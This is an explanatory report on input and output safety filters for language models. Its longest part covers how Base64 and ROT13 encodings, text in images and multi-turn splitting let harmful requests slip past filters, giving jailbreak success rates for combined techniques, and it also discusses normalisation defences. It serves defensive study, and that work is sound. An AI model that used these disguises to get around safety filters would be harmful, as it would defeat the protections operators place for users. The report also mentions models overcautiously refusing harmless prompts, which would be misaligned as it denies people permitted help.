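# Safety filters on the inputs and outputs of language models: encoded text, text in images and harmful intent spread over several turns

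## What safety filters read and how they are judged

A safety filter is a program that reads what goes into a language model, what comes out of it, or both, and blocks text that looks harmful. Companies that offer chat assistants use these filters to keep people from obtaining things like instructions for a weapon. The filter is separate from the model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes guardrails, the industry's broader term for such systems, as safety layers around the core model.

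Developers of commercial models usually also train the model itself to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Training and filtering fail in different ways. A model has to interpret a request in order to refuse it, and a prompt can use role-play or a false claim of authority to make it comply instead, which is called a jailbreak. A filter only returns a verdict, so a jailbreak that works on the model must still get the wrong verdict from the filter. Developers can also replace a filter quickly, whereas changing what the model refuses requires training it again.

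### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose a user asks an assistant which cleaning products they should never store together. The question is harmless, but an accurate answer mentions toxic gas, so a filter could wrongly flag the answer as harmful.

The input filter reads the question before any reply exists, so it can judge only the user's wording. If it doesn't flag the question, the model reads it along with the operator's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. Refusal training takes effect at this stage, and an overcautious model might decline to answer. If the model instead advises keeping bleach away from ammonia, the output filter reads that answer, and the user sees it unless the filter flags it.

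Not every system has all the parts in the table below, and the designs differ mostly in how much text each part receives.

| Component | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's prompt, before the model answers |
| Model with refusal training | The operator's instructions, the conversation, any attached files or images |
| Output filter | The reply, whole or as the model produces it |
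| Exchange classifier | The reply together with the prompt that produced it |
| Conversation-level detector | Every turn so far |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numerical states, no text at all |

If a model replies "Yes, in equal parts", an output filter that reads only the reply will find nothing harmful. An exchange classifier also reads the user's message, so it can check what the user proposed to mix.

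When a filter flags an exchange, the operator can have the system block it and show a stock message, or stop a reply halfway through. Less drastic options include switching to a more restricted model or running a slower, more careful second check.

### From word lists to guard models

The oldest kind of filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes almost no computation to run, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. But it doesn't account for context. A list that contains "kill" blocks a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, and it misses any threat that uses none of the listed words.

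Small trained classifiers came next. People label thousands of texts as harmful or harmless, and a modest neural network learns from them to score new text for each category of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classifier, which covered eight categories, including self-harm, violence and threatening hate. Harmful examples were scarce in real traffic, so the team used the current version of the classifier to pick out likely or doubtful cases for people to label. This found up to 22 times more undesired text than random sampling. Earlier versions had also learned to rate a bare mention of Black women as hateful with high confidence, and the team had to write tens of thousands of artificial counterexamples to reduce the effect.

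Tools like this one came out of the moderation of online posts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists why they fitted chat assistants badly. None of them treated the user's text and the assistant's text as separate problems, although users mostly ask for information and assistants supply it. Each tool also enforced a fixed policy and used a small network that understood less than a large language model does.

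In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that works as a safety filter. Meta fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies. Llama Guard's input has four parts: a list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required format of the verdict. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" verdict is followed by the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe. Because the model predicts the verdict as a word, the probability of that word can also be used as a score.

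Most guard models still follow this pattern. *Bielik Guard* (2026) lists Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which covers 119 languages and adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Some newer models handle more than text. OpenRouter's catalogue entry *nemotron 3.5 content safety* describes an NVIDIA model from June 2026 that accepts images as well as text and labels both the prompt and the reply. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) also covers video and audio. With Shieldstral, announced in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026), the operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The score is the relative probability of "yes", so the operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

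An operator can also prompt a general model to act as the judge instead of using a specialised product. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared both approaches across 33 systems from 17 developers.

### Judging a reply before it is finished

Chat assistants show their replies word by word, so an output filter that waits for the full reply either delays all of it or flags harmful text after the user has read it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three options. The filter can judge the finished reply once. It can judge after every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step, as Anthropic's output classifier does in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Or it can judge after every sentence, as *SentGuard* proposes. The *SentGuard* system holds text in a buffer, so that while the user reads one sentence,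 the filter checks the next and the model writes the one after that.

Checking a reply repeatedly as it is written gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If a filter had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each sentence, and these errors were independent, it would interrupt 18% of harmless twenty-sentence replies. Yu and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested Qwen3Guard. On one test set, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% on finished replies, measured by F1, which combines misses and false alarms. When they ran the version designed for whole replies after each sentence instead, it flagged 45% of the safe replies at some point.

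A version of Qwen3Guard built for streaming lowered that to about 13%, but it caught only 37% of unsafe replies by the second sentence, compared with 52% for the other version. SentGuard reports catching 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagging 7.41% of safe ones. Its training data came from the same collection as one of its five test sets, which probably inflates its results. Even if the 7.41% figure is accurate, SentGuard would flag about one safe reply in fourteen, which is too many for a popular assistant to cut off.

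### False alarms when harm is rare

Most filters give each exchange a score, and the operator treats the exchange as flagged if its score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare harmful exchanges are.

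In an example with invented numbers, a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter flags 1,000 exchanges, including all 10 harmful ones. The true-positive rate is 100%, and the false-positive rate is 990 out of 999,990, or about 0.1%. Precision is only 10 out of 1,000, so 99% of the flags are wrong even though the other two rates look good.

Overall accuracy hides this completely. The filter labels 99.9% of exchanges correctly, and a filter that never flagged anything would do better still, at 99.999%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general relation, in which p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate:

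precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-positive rate is also tiny. For half of its flags to be correct, the hypothetical filter could raise only 10 false alarms in the million.

Moving the threshold trades one error against the other. The table continues the example, again with invented numbers.

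| Threshold | Flags | Harmful exchanges caught | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 5 of 10 | 0.01% | 5% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Low | 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 1% | 0.1% |

Which row is best depends on what a flag does. If it only sends the exchange to a second, better filter, 990 false alarms in a million are acceptable, but that is far too many if it closes the user's account.

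Real base rates vary, but they are low. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and threatening hate in 0.017%. At the self-harm rate, the invented filter would have a precision of about 29% with its middle threshold. Measured detectors do far worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a related task, detecting when an outsider has taken control of an AI agent. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time, but with attacks at 2% of cases and a threshold set to catch about 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumed a rate of 8%, which makes high precision easier to reach, but no model it tested could catch at least three quarters of the bad cases while getting 70% of its flags right.

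Test sets for guard models usually look nothing like this. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts, of which 54.7% were unsafe. One of the models, Qwen3Guard, has a "controversial" label that an operator can count as safe or unsafe, which is similar to moving a threshold. When the label counted as safe, the 4-billion-parameter version caught 46.75% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 89.12%. Counting it as unsafe raised the share caught to 83.97% and lowered precision to 68.79%.

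The filter's precision of 69% is due mostly to half of the test prompts being unsafe. The published figures imply that the filter flagged about 46% of the safe prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 0.2%.

Qwen3Guard would almost certainly not flag 46% of ordinary traffic. Waibl and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version, also counting "controversial" as harmful, and it flagged none of their harmless prompts. The difference comes less from the filter than from what each team meant by harmless. Harsh and colleagues drew all their safe prompts from a collection of web text that an automatic toxicity score divides into safe and unsafe, so many are borderline. Waibl and colleagues left borderline cases out. They also had only 300 harmless prompts, and flagging none of 300 is statistically compatible with a true rate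 of up to about 1%, ten times the rate in the invented example.

The same study also tested detectors on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The median specialised detector wrongly flagged 50.4% of them, and the median general model 14.2%. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the real jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless imitations. It had mostly learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak. Buyers can learn very little from a detector's true-positive rate unless they also know its false-positive rate and what kind of harmless examples it was tested on.

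### Fixed tests and opponents who adapt

The usual measure for a whole system is the attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful answer under a stated scoring rule. It differs from the share that a filter misses, because an attempt can get past the filter and still fail. In an invented example, the input filter stops 70 of 100 harmful attempts, the model refuses 20 of the remaining 30, and the output filter stops 7 of the last 10. Three succeed, so the attack success rate is 3%, although each layer let through about a third of what reached it.

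That arithmetic is the argument for layered safeguards, but it assumes a fixed set of attempts. A person who wants an answer watches what gets blocked, changes the wording and tries again, and needs only one prompt that passes every layer. A filter that catches 99% of a published collection may therefore catch a smaller share of the prompts this person writes.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model processes). Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each one with methods tuned to it, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. For two defences that work by rewording the model's instructions, it rose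 from about 1% under a standard set of attacks to over 95%.

Few real users have the computing power that Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers. The researchers say they wanted to learn whether a defence can be broken, regardless of how hard it is to do. A filter that takes an expert a week to break may still stop nearly everyone else, and an operator who closes accounts after repeated flags limits the number of tries. Filters can therefore still be useful, but a near-zero success rate for old attacks is no evidence that a filter will stop new ones. The same limit applies to the detection rates in the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, who deliberately left out attacks optimised against a particular target.

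### Why the filter is usually the smaller model

Few operators build a filter as capable as the model it guards, because running one would take too much money and time. The filter has to check every exchange, though the vast majority are harmless, and when replies are streamed it has to keep up with the model's output. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest of the three Llama 2 sizes largely to keep running costs down. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) goes much smaller, presenting a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters as a rival to guard models with 7 to 27 billion. Operators can also save compute by screening every exchange with a filter that needs little of it and sending only the suspicious ones to a filter that needs more, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

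For plainly worded requests, specialised filters appear to work about as well as general models. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the best of both kinds caught 93% to 96% of harmful text, and the specialised filters typically ran about five times faster. Harsh and colleagues found no significant correlation between a guard model's size and its quality, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 slightly below its 8-billion-parameter predecessor at judging replies.

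On disguised requests (jailbreaks), however, general models had the higher median detection rate in three of four test sets and raised fewer false alarms, though the closed commercial ones cost ten to a hundred times more to run. A small filter may lack the computing power to decode a request that a larger model understands at once, and cryptographers have derived formal limits on filtering from this gap.

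Three kinds of disguise can hide a harmful request from a filter while leaving it readable to the model. The first is encoding, which rewrites text by a public rule. ROT13, for example, moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "good morning" becomes "tbbq zbeavat". A filter that cannot decode the text cannot recognize a request that the model still understands. The second is putting text inside an image, which reaches the model as pixels, so a filter that accepts only typed text never receives it. The third is splitting a harmful task over several turns that are each harmless alone, which leaves a filter that judges one message at a time with nothing to flag.

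## Base64 and ROT13 requests: the 2023 experiments and later tests

Base64 and ROT13 are encodings that can hide a request from a filter. Neither uses a secret key, so anyone who recognises the encoding can undo it. Programmers use Base64 to send files through channels that accept only text, and people on internet forums have long used ROT13 to keep readers from seeing spoilers and punchlines by accident.

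### How the encodings work

Computers store each letter of plain English as a byte, a group of eight bits (ones and zeros). Base64 takes three bytes at a time, which makes 24 bits, cuts these into four groups of six and replaces each group with one character. Six bits can form 64 patterns, hence the name. The values 0 to 63 stand for the capital letters, the small letters, the digits, a plus sign and a slash, in that order. The first three letters of "Hello" turn into four characters:

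```
letters      H         e         l
bytes        01001000  01100101  01101100
six bits     010010  000110  010101  101100
values       18      6       21      44
characters   S       G       V       s
```

The remaining letters, "lo", supply only 16 bits. The encoder appends two zeros to make three groups of six bits, which become "bG8", and adds an equals sign as the fourth character. "Hello" therefore becomes "SGVsbG8=".

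Base64's six-bit groups cut across letter boundaries, so no letter has a fixed replacement and the spelling of an encoded word depends on where it falls in the sentence. With a single space in front of it, "Hello" becomes "IEhlbGxv". A word list would need several encoded spellings of every forbidden word.

ROT13 is much simpler. It replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "Hello" becomes "Uryyb". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the rule a second time restores the original. Spaces, digits and punctuation don't change, and double letters stay double, like the "yy" in "Uryyb".

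Language models can learn these rules without being explicitly taught them. A model is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web, where pages can carry small images as Base64 and programming tutorials print strings next to their encoded forms. As the model gets better at predicting such pages, it learns some of the encoding rules. Base64 is probably far more common online than ROT13, which may be why models read it better, although a person decoding by hand would find ROT13 easier.

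### The 2023 experiments

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt ran the best-known test of encoded requests in *Jailbroken* (2023). In April and May of that year, they tried 30 ways of prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. These models are now several generations old, so the success rates are out of date, but the paper's explanation of them still influences how researchers think about filters.

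The main test set had 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the other half from transcripts in which Anthropic's testers had tried to draw out harmful replies. Both companies had used examples like these to guide their safety training, so the models should have refused these requests. The researchers sorted the replies by hand into refusals, harmful answers on the topic of the request, and unclear cases, such as when a model misunderstood the question. They did not grade the harmful answers for accuracy.

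When the 32 requests were in plain text, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one and Claude to none. When the requests were in Base64 and the prompt also asked for a reply in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 (34%) and Claude to 12 (38%). Wei and colleagues also tested encoding only the request and only the reply, to find out which mattered.

| Text in Base64 | Harmful answers, GPT-4 | Harmful answers, Claude v1.3 |
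|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Request only | 3 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Reply only | 2 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Request and reply | 11 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

The researchers concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, and that doing both works best by far. Their results support the second conclusion well but barely support the first. On GPT-4, encoding the request worked only one more time out of 32 than encoding the reply, and on Claude, encoding the reply worked more often. When the researchers reran their Base64 tests on the OpenAI models after finding a typo in one prompt, the counts changed by up to one, which is as large as the difference on GPT-4.

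It is less obvious why encoding the reply helps an attacker. Each piece of a reply depends on the ones before it, so the opening words affect whether a refusal follows. Wei and colleagues think encoding disturbs this dependence. Encoding would also get the reply past an output filter that cannot decode it, though their experiment did not measure this.

Base64 alone was a moderately effective attack. It worked much better when combined with other kinds of instructions that push a model towards compliance. The strongest combination got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 94% of the 32 requests, and a slightly simpler one got Claude to do so for 84%. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, the best combinations reached 93% on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude.

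The techniques also reinforced one another when combined. The simplest combination joined Base64 to two other techniques. Separately, the three obtained 0, 5 and 12 harmful answers from Claude, and together they obtained 21, so at least four requests succeeded only when the techniques were combined. Wei and colleagues did not test the same combinations without Base64, so its share of the effect is unknown. Still, a developer who tests a model against each known technique separately would underestimate what an attacker can do by combining them.

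Most replies to the ROT13 requests were unclear. GPT-4 gave 5 harmful answers and 7 refusals, and its other 20 replies were unclear. Claude gave 1 harmful answer and 29 unclear replies.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, had the same trouble with Base64. It gave one harmful answer, and 29 of its 32 replies were unclear. It also failed a harmless encoded control question, whose answer was a unicorn. The model resisted Base64 because it could not read it. It was not hard to jailbreak in general, since a popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of the requests.

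### Why refusal training did not carry over

Wei and colleagues call their explanation mismatched generalisation. A model first learns skills such as reading Base64 from a vast and varied collection of text. Developers then use a far smaller set of examples to train it to refuse harmful requests, and probably few or none of these examples are in Base64. The model can follow encoded instructions, but its training to refuse may not extend to them. If it doesn't, the model answers an encoded harmful request like any other.

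GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow encoded requests, but GPT-4 could, and it refused them less often than requests in plain text. Its greater ability had created a weakness that the older model did not have. The researchers expected this pattern to continue and guessed that GPT-5 might learn to follow ROT13 too. In their view, a larger model does not solve the problem, because refusal training has to cover every new skill.

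The mismatch was only partial. GPT-4 still refused 21 of the 32 Base64 requests and Claude refused 18, so refusal carried over to encoded text in more than half of cases. The researchers also had no access to the companies' training data, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. The results would also fit another explanation, that a model judges content less well when it has to decode and answer at the same time. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a model whose safety training is open to inspection.

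Adding the missing examples to the training set protects a model against the disguise they cover. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. It even refused the harmless control question when that question appeared inside a role-play prompt. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

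A list of disguises to train against would never be complete. In one experiment, the models produced their own disguises. Claude used Base64, and GPT-4 used Spanish with digits replacing some letters.

Based on these results, Wei and colleagues also argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. They give the example of a filter that fails because it cannot decode Base64. Most filters in use fall short of parity because they are smaller than the models they protect.

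The demand for parity is too strong for Base64 and ROT13, because a few lines of ordinary code can decode either one without a language model, and a filter can then read the plain text. The argument is more convincing for disguises that no programmer has anticipated. A capable model can work out an unfamiliar rule from the prompt alone, but no ready-made decoder exists for a newly invented rule.

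### Later tests on open models

Base64 and ROT13 attacks succeeded far less often in 2026 tests of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, than in the 2023 experiments. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested five open models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on 200 harmful requests from two standard collections. An automated judge labelled each reply as harmful or not. With Base64, the attack success rate was zero for three models, 0.5% for Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and 1.5% for Qwen2.5 (14 billion). With ROT13, it was zero for all five.

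The low Base64 success rates probably mean that the five models couldn't read the encoded requests, so they don't prove that refusal training has since caught up with encoded text. Every model answered fewer of the requests in Base64 than in plain text, where the rates were already only 1% to 2.5%. The same models were not robust to other attacks. Averaged over six other kinds of jailbreak, the success rate ranged from 10.9% on Llama 3 to 47.5% on the larger Gemma 2.

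Two further results support this. Only the two largest models gave any harmful answers in the Base64 tests, although they gave just four in total. And when Coalson and Hong removed the vowels from the requests, which leaves English fairly legible, the success rate on Llama 3 rose to 9%.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report whether their models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion), could decode the text. None of the three could decode ROT13, and Llama could not decode Base64 either, so the researchers dropped those tests. The two Qwen models could decode Base64, and their results look much worse than those of Coalson and Hong. For 150 harmful requests in Base64, 20.9% of the smaller Qwen model's replies and 17.8% of the larger one's counted as harmful.

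Both papers tested Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, but Coalson and Hong report 1.5% and Orgad and colleagues report 20.9%. Much of the difference probably comes from how they scored the replies. Coalson and Hong's judge gives a yes or a no. Orgad and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automated scorer that rates each reply from 0 to 1 according to how willing the model was and how specific its help was. Their 20.9% is the share of replies that scored above 0.3, a low threshold that a partly helpful answer can pass. The average score over all replies was only 0.139.

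For comparison with that average, another part of the same study tested the requests in ordinary English. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.088, and the larger one scored 0.095, against 0.112 in Base64. The encoding raised the smaller model's score modestly, while the increase on the larger model was less than the variation between repeated runs.

The two papers also drew their requests from different collections, and Orgad and colleagues included categories such as hate speech and adult content. Measuring how much of the gap each difference explains would require a run that scores the same replies under both rules. The two results are still compatible. Qwen2.5 can read some Base64 and occasionally gives a partly harmful answer, but a strict judge rates few of those answers as harmful.

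Orgad and colleagues ran the test for a different purpose, and their main experiment bears on mismatched generalisation. They set to zero the parameters that the models rely on to write harmful replies, at most about 0.001% of the total. They had identified these parameters using plain-text requests, but the share of replies above 0.3 also fell on Base64 requests, from 20.9% to 2.0% on the smaller Qwen model and from 17.8% to 3.1% on the larger.

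Encoding a request changes how it looks, but the model still has to produce the same harmful answer. Changing how the model produces such answers can therefore work on encoded requests that refusal training does not cover. The altered models also refused more harmless questions, and some of the improvement could come from their being worse at decoding.

### Refusing a request or failing to read it

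Most tests record only whether an attack succeeded, so they don't distinguish a model that understood a request and refused it from one that couldn't decode it. Some studies count a jailbreak as successful whenever the reply contains no standard refusal phrase, but Orgad and colleagues found that this rule also counts rambling and off-topic text as success.

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sorted model replies into four categories: harmful, safe, failure to understand, and too garbled to classify. The study put each of 300 harmful requests into six altered forms, including Base64 with an instruction to decode it. Five open models answered every prompt once, and a much larger language model classified most of the replies.

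In plain text, 22.87% of the replies were harmful and almost all the rest were safe. In Base64, only 0.13% were harmful, or 2 replies out of 1,500, but 65.60% were failures to understand. Only 32.93% were safe in the sense that the model had apparently understood and declined. A two-way score would make the drop in harmful replies look like a huge gain in safety. Maddula also followed the 343 requests that had produced a harmful answer in plain text. In Base64, 299 of them led to a failure to understand, 34 to a safe reply and 10 to a reply too garbled to classify.

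The models differed enormously. The number at the end of each name gives the size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Harmful in plain text | Harmful in Base64 | Not understood in Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.00% | 0.67% | 16.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67% | 0% | 27.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.33% | 0% | 91.67% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.33% | 0% | 96.33% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.00% | 0% | 96.67% |

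Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to nine in ten plain requests, so it had very little refusal training. It gave none when the requests were in Base64. It often wrote that it had decoded the text and then produced something unrelated. It replied to one request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce, and to another about breaking into a wireless network with instructions for a paper aeroplane. Gemma 2 9B had the fewest failures to understand the requests. It was also the only model to give any harmful answers to Base64 requests, but it gave only two, which is too few to support a conclusion.

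The share of safe replies probably overstates how well the models did, because Maddula counts a short refusal as safe, and a model can write "I cannot help with that" without having decoded anything. Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe reply to almost three quarters of the Base64 requests, yet Orgad and colleagues found that it cannot decode Base64. If they are right, most of those refusals were reactions to a suspicious-looking prompt. The model would presumably also refuse harmless encoded text, but Maddula did not test this.

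The automated judge also made errors in the other direction. A person checked 29 replies to prompts in Base64 and two other heavily altered forms, all of which the judge had marked as failures to understand. The person agreed with 19 of the labels, considered six of the other replies safe and two harmful, and could not classify the remaining two. The judge therefore seems to overstate how often models fail to understand, and it may have missed a few harmful answers. Because 299 of 343 cases went the same way, the broad finding would hold even if many labels were wrong.

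The models were also small, and Maddula ran them in compressed versions, which may have made them worse at decoding. A sixth, larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, returned empty replies to all 300 Base64 requests, apparently because of a limit on output length. A two-way score would have counted all of these replies as safe. Maddula left the model out of the main results.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

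An attacker needs a good answer, and encoding the request can make the answer worse. Decoding takes work that the model could otherwise put into the problem, and a decoding error can spoil everything after it. The 2023 experiments provide little evidence about this loss of quality. Wei and colleagues had the impression that the harmful answers were often informative and accurate, but they did not measure this.

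A common way to measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy is to apply it to harmless test questions and count how many the model still answers correctly. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They used two attacks that had got past the company's earlier filters. Both attacks split the request into fragments and disguised the reply, so they were more elaborate than plain Base64 or ROT13. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without either attack, 32.3% under one and 49% under the other.

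Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model kept roughly 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. Someone who used the first attack to get past a filter would have received answers to hard scientific questions that were barely better than chance.

This loss gives defenders some protection, because a filter that forces attackers into clumsy disguises also makes the answers worse, but the protection is unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues point to the wide gap between their two results and expect attackers to find disguises that reduce answer quality less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the loss shrinks as models become more capable and can be small on the most advanced ("frontier") models.

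The near-zero success rates of small open models are therefore a poor guide to stronger ones. Much of their resistance to Base64 came from an inability to read it, which is likely to disappear as models improve. Depending on its training, a stronger model may recognise a harmful encoded request and refuse it, as GPT-4 did with most of the 32 requests in 2023, or it may decode the request correctly and give a better answer than any of the models in these tests could have given. Developers can find out which it does only by testing that model with both harmful and harmless encoded questions. The harmless ones show whether it can read the encoding.

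A small assistant that cannot read Base64 is harmless when sent a request in Base64, but a guard model with the same limitation lets the request through. Many guard models are about as small as the models that failed these tests. Coalson and Hong, for example, obtained no harmful answers with either encoding from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant, which is closely related to the first Llama Guard. The guard model's training on labelled conversations in ordinary language is unlikely to have taught it to decode.

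## Filters that decode or flag encoded text

Guard models miss nearly every harmful request written in Base64 or ROT13. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard (7 billion). They took 100 harmful requests from a public collection, rewrote each one in 19 ways and named the encoding in the prompt. The table shows how many requests each guard blocked in six of the 19 forms.

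| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| ROT13 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full-width letters | 85 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Look-alike letters come from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a". Full-width letters are wide Latin letters used in Chinese and Japanese typesetting. The published figures imply that the two guards blocked 98 and 99 of the same 100 requests in plain text. A count of zero blocked requests out of 100 is compatible with a true blocking rate of up to about 4%, which is still far below the plain-text rates.

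Both guards also block many harmless requests, at least in this collection, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama Guard 3 blocked 23 of the 100 harmless requests in plain text, and WildGuard blocked 45. When the requests are written in look-alike letters, the figures work out to about 39 and 23, respectively.

A guard can miss an encoded request because it can't decode the request, or because it decodes the request but still returns "safe". More training could correct the second fault but probably not the first. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the guards' internal activations for plain requests, then applied it to the encoded ones. When the requests were encoded with invisible characters, the probe found harmful content in about 8 requests out of 100 that Llama Guard 3 had passed, and in about 7 out of 100 that WildGuard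 had passed.

The probe gave no reliable reading for Base64 or ROT13. In an early analysis, it seemed to find harmful content in 77 of 100 requests written in a letter-shift cipher similar to ROT13, none of which Llama Guard 3 had blocked. The researchers discarded that result because the language model underlying the guard cannot decode the cipher. The zeros in the table are still most likely due to the guard's inability to decode the text, since Llama Guard 3 is a retrained Llama 3.1, and Orgad and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 cannot decode Base64 or ROT13.

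Both guards date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but some commercial filters had the same weakness in 2025. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that some specialised products detected almost none of the requests in Base64. Asking a general language model whether a request was harmful worked much better overall.

### Decoding before filtering

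If a guard can't decode encoded text, an operator can decode the text with ordinary software before passing it to the guard. Engineers call this normalisation. In the example below, someone has encoded a harmless phrase with ROT13 and then Base64.

```
message       Please pass on R3JuIG5nIHNiaGU= to the others.
candidate     R3JuIG5nIHNiaGU=
after Base64  Grn ng sbhe
after ROT13   Tea at four
scanned text  Please pass on Tea at four to the others.
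```

The normaliser first looks for strings that could be encoded text. For Base64, this means an unbroken run of the 64 permitted characters, with a length divisible by four. Many English words fit that description, including "book", so the normaliser also needs a minimum length, perhaps twelve characters. It will still pick up words like "illustration", but that word doesn't decode to readable text, so the normaliser discards the result and leaves the word unchanged.

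ROT13 text has no special characters to search for, so the normaliser has to decode the text and check whether the result contains more dictionary words than the original. "Grn ng sbhe" contains none and "Tea at four" contains three, so the normaliser keeps the decoded version.

After each successful decoding, the normaliser runs again on the result, because the sender may have encoded the text more than once. It needs a limit of, say, three rounds, because each round tries several decoders on several strings and anyone could otherwise slow the service down with text encoded many times over. If the text still looks encoded after the last round, the operator needs another rule for handling it.

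The filter then scans the sentence with the decoded text in place of the encoded text. It should also scan the original, in case the decoder made a mistake. The model can receive the original message. If it received the decoded version, a student who asked how Base64 works would get an answer about a message with no Base64 in it.

To handle disguised letters, the normaliser deletes invisible characters and uses a table to replace full-width and look-alike letters with ordinary ones. Replacing every Cyrillic "а" would damage real Russian text, so the normaliser might replace look-alikes only in words that mix two alphabets. Digits that stand for letters are harder to handle, because turning every 3 into an "e" corrects "h3llo" but also changes "3 apples" to "e apples".

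In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested normalisation on more than 22,000 prompts. They put a Base64 decoder, a decoder for Caesar ciphers (which shift each letter by a fixed number of places, as ROT13 does) and a translator for other languages in front of Llama Guard. The prompts included ten kinds of jailbreak, several of which used no encoding. Llama Guard alone blocked 57.65% of the jailbreaks, and adding the tools raised this by 18.58 percentage points.

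The paper also reports a score that combines the share of attacks blocked with the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged. One can calculate from this score that Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 0.1% of safe prompts both with and without the decoders. This is encouraging, but the decoders would make little difference if few of the safe prompts contained anything to decode.

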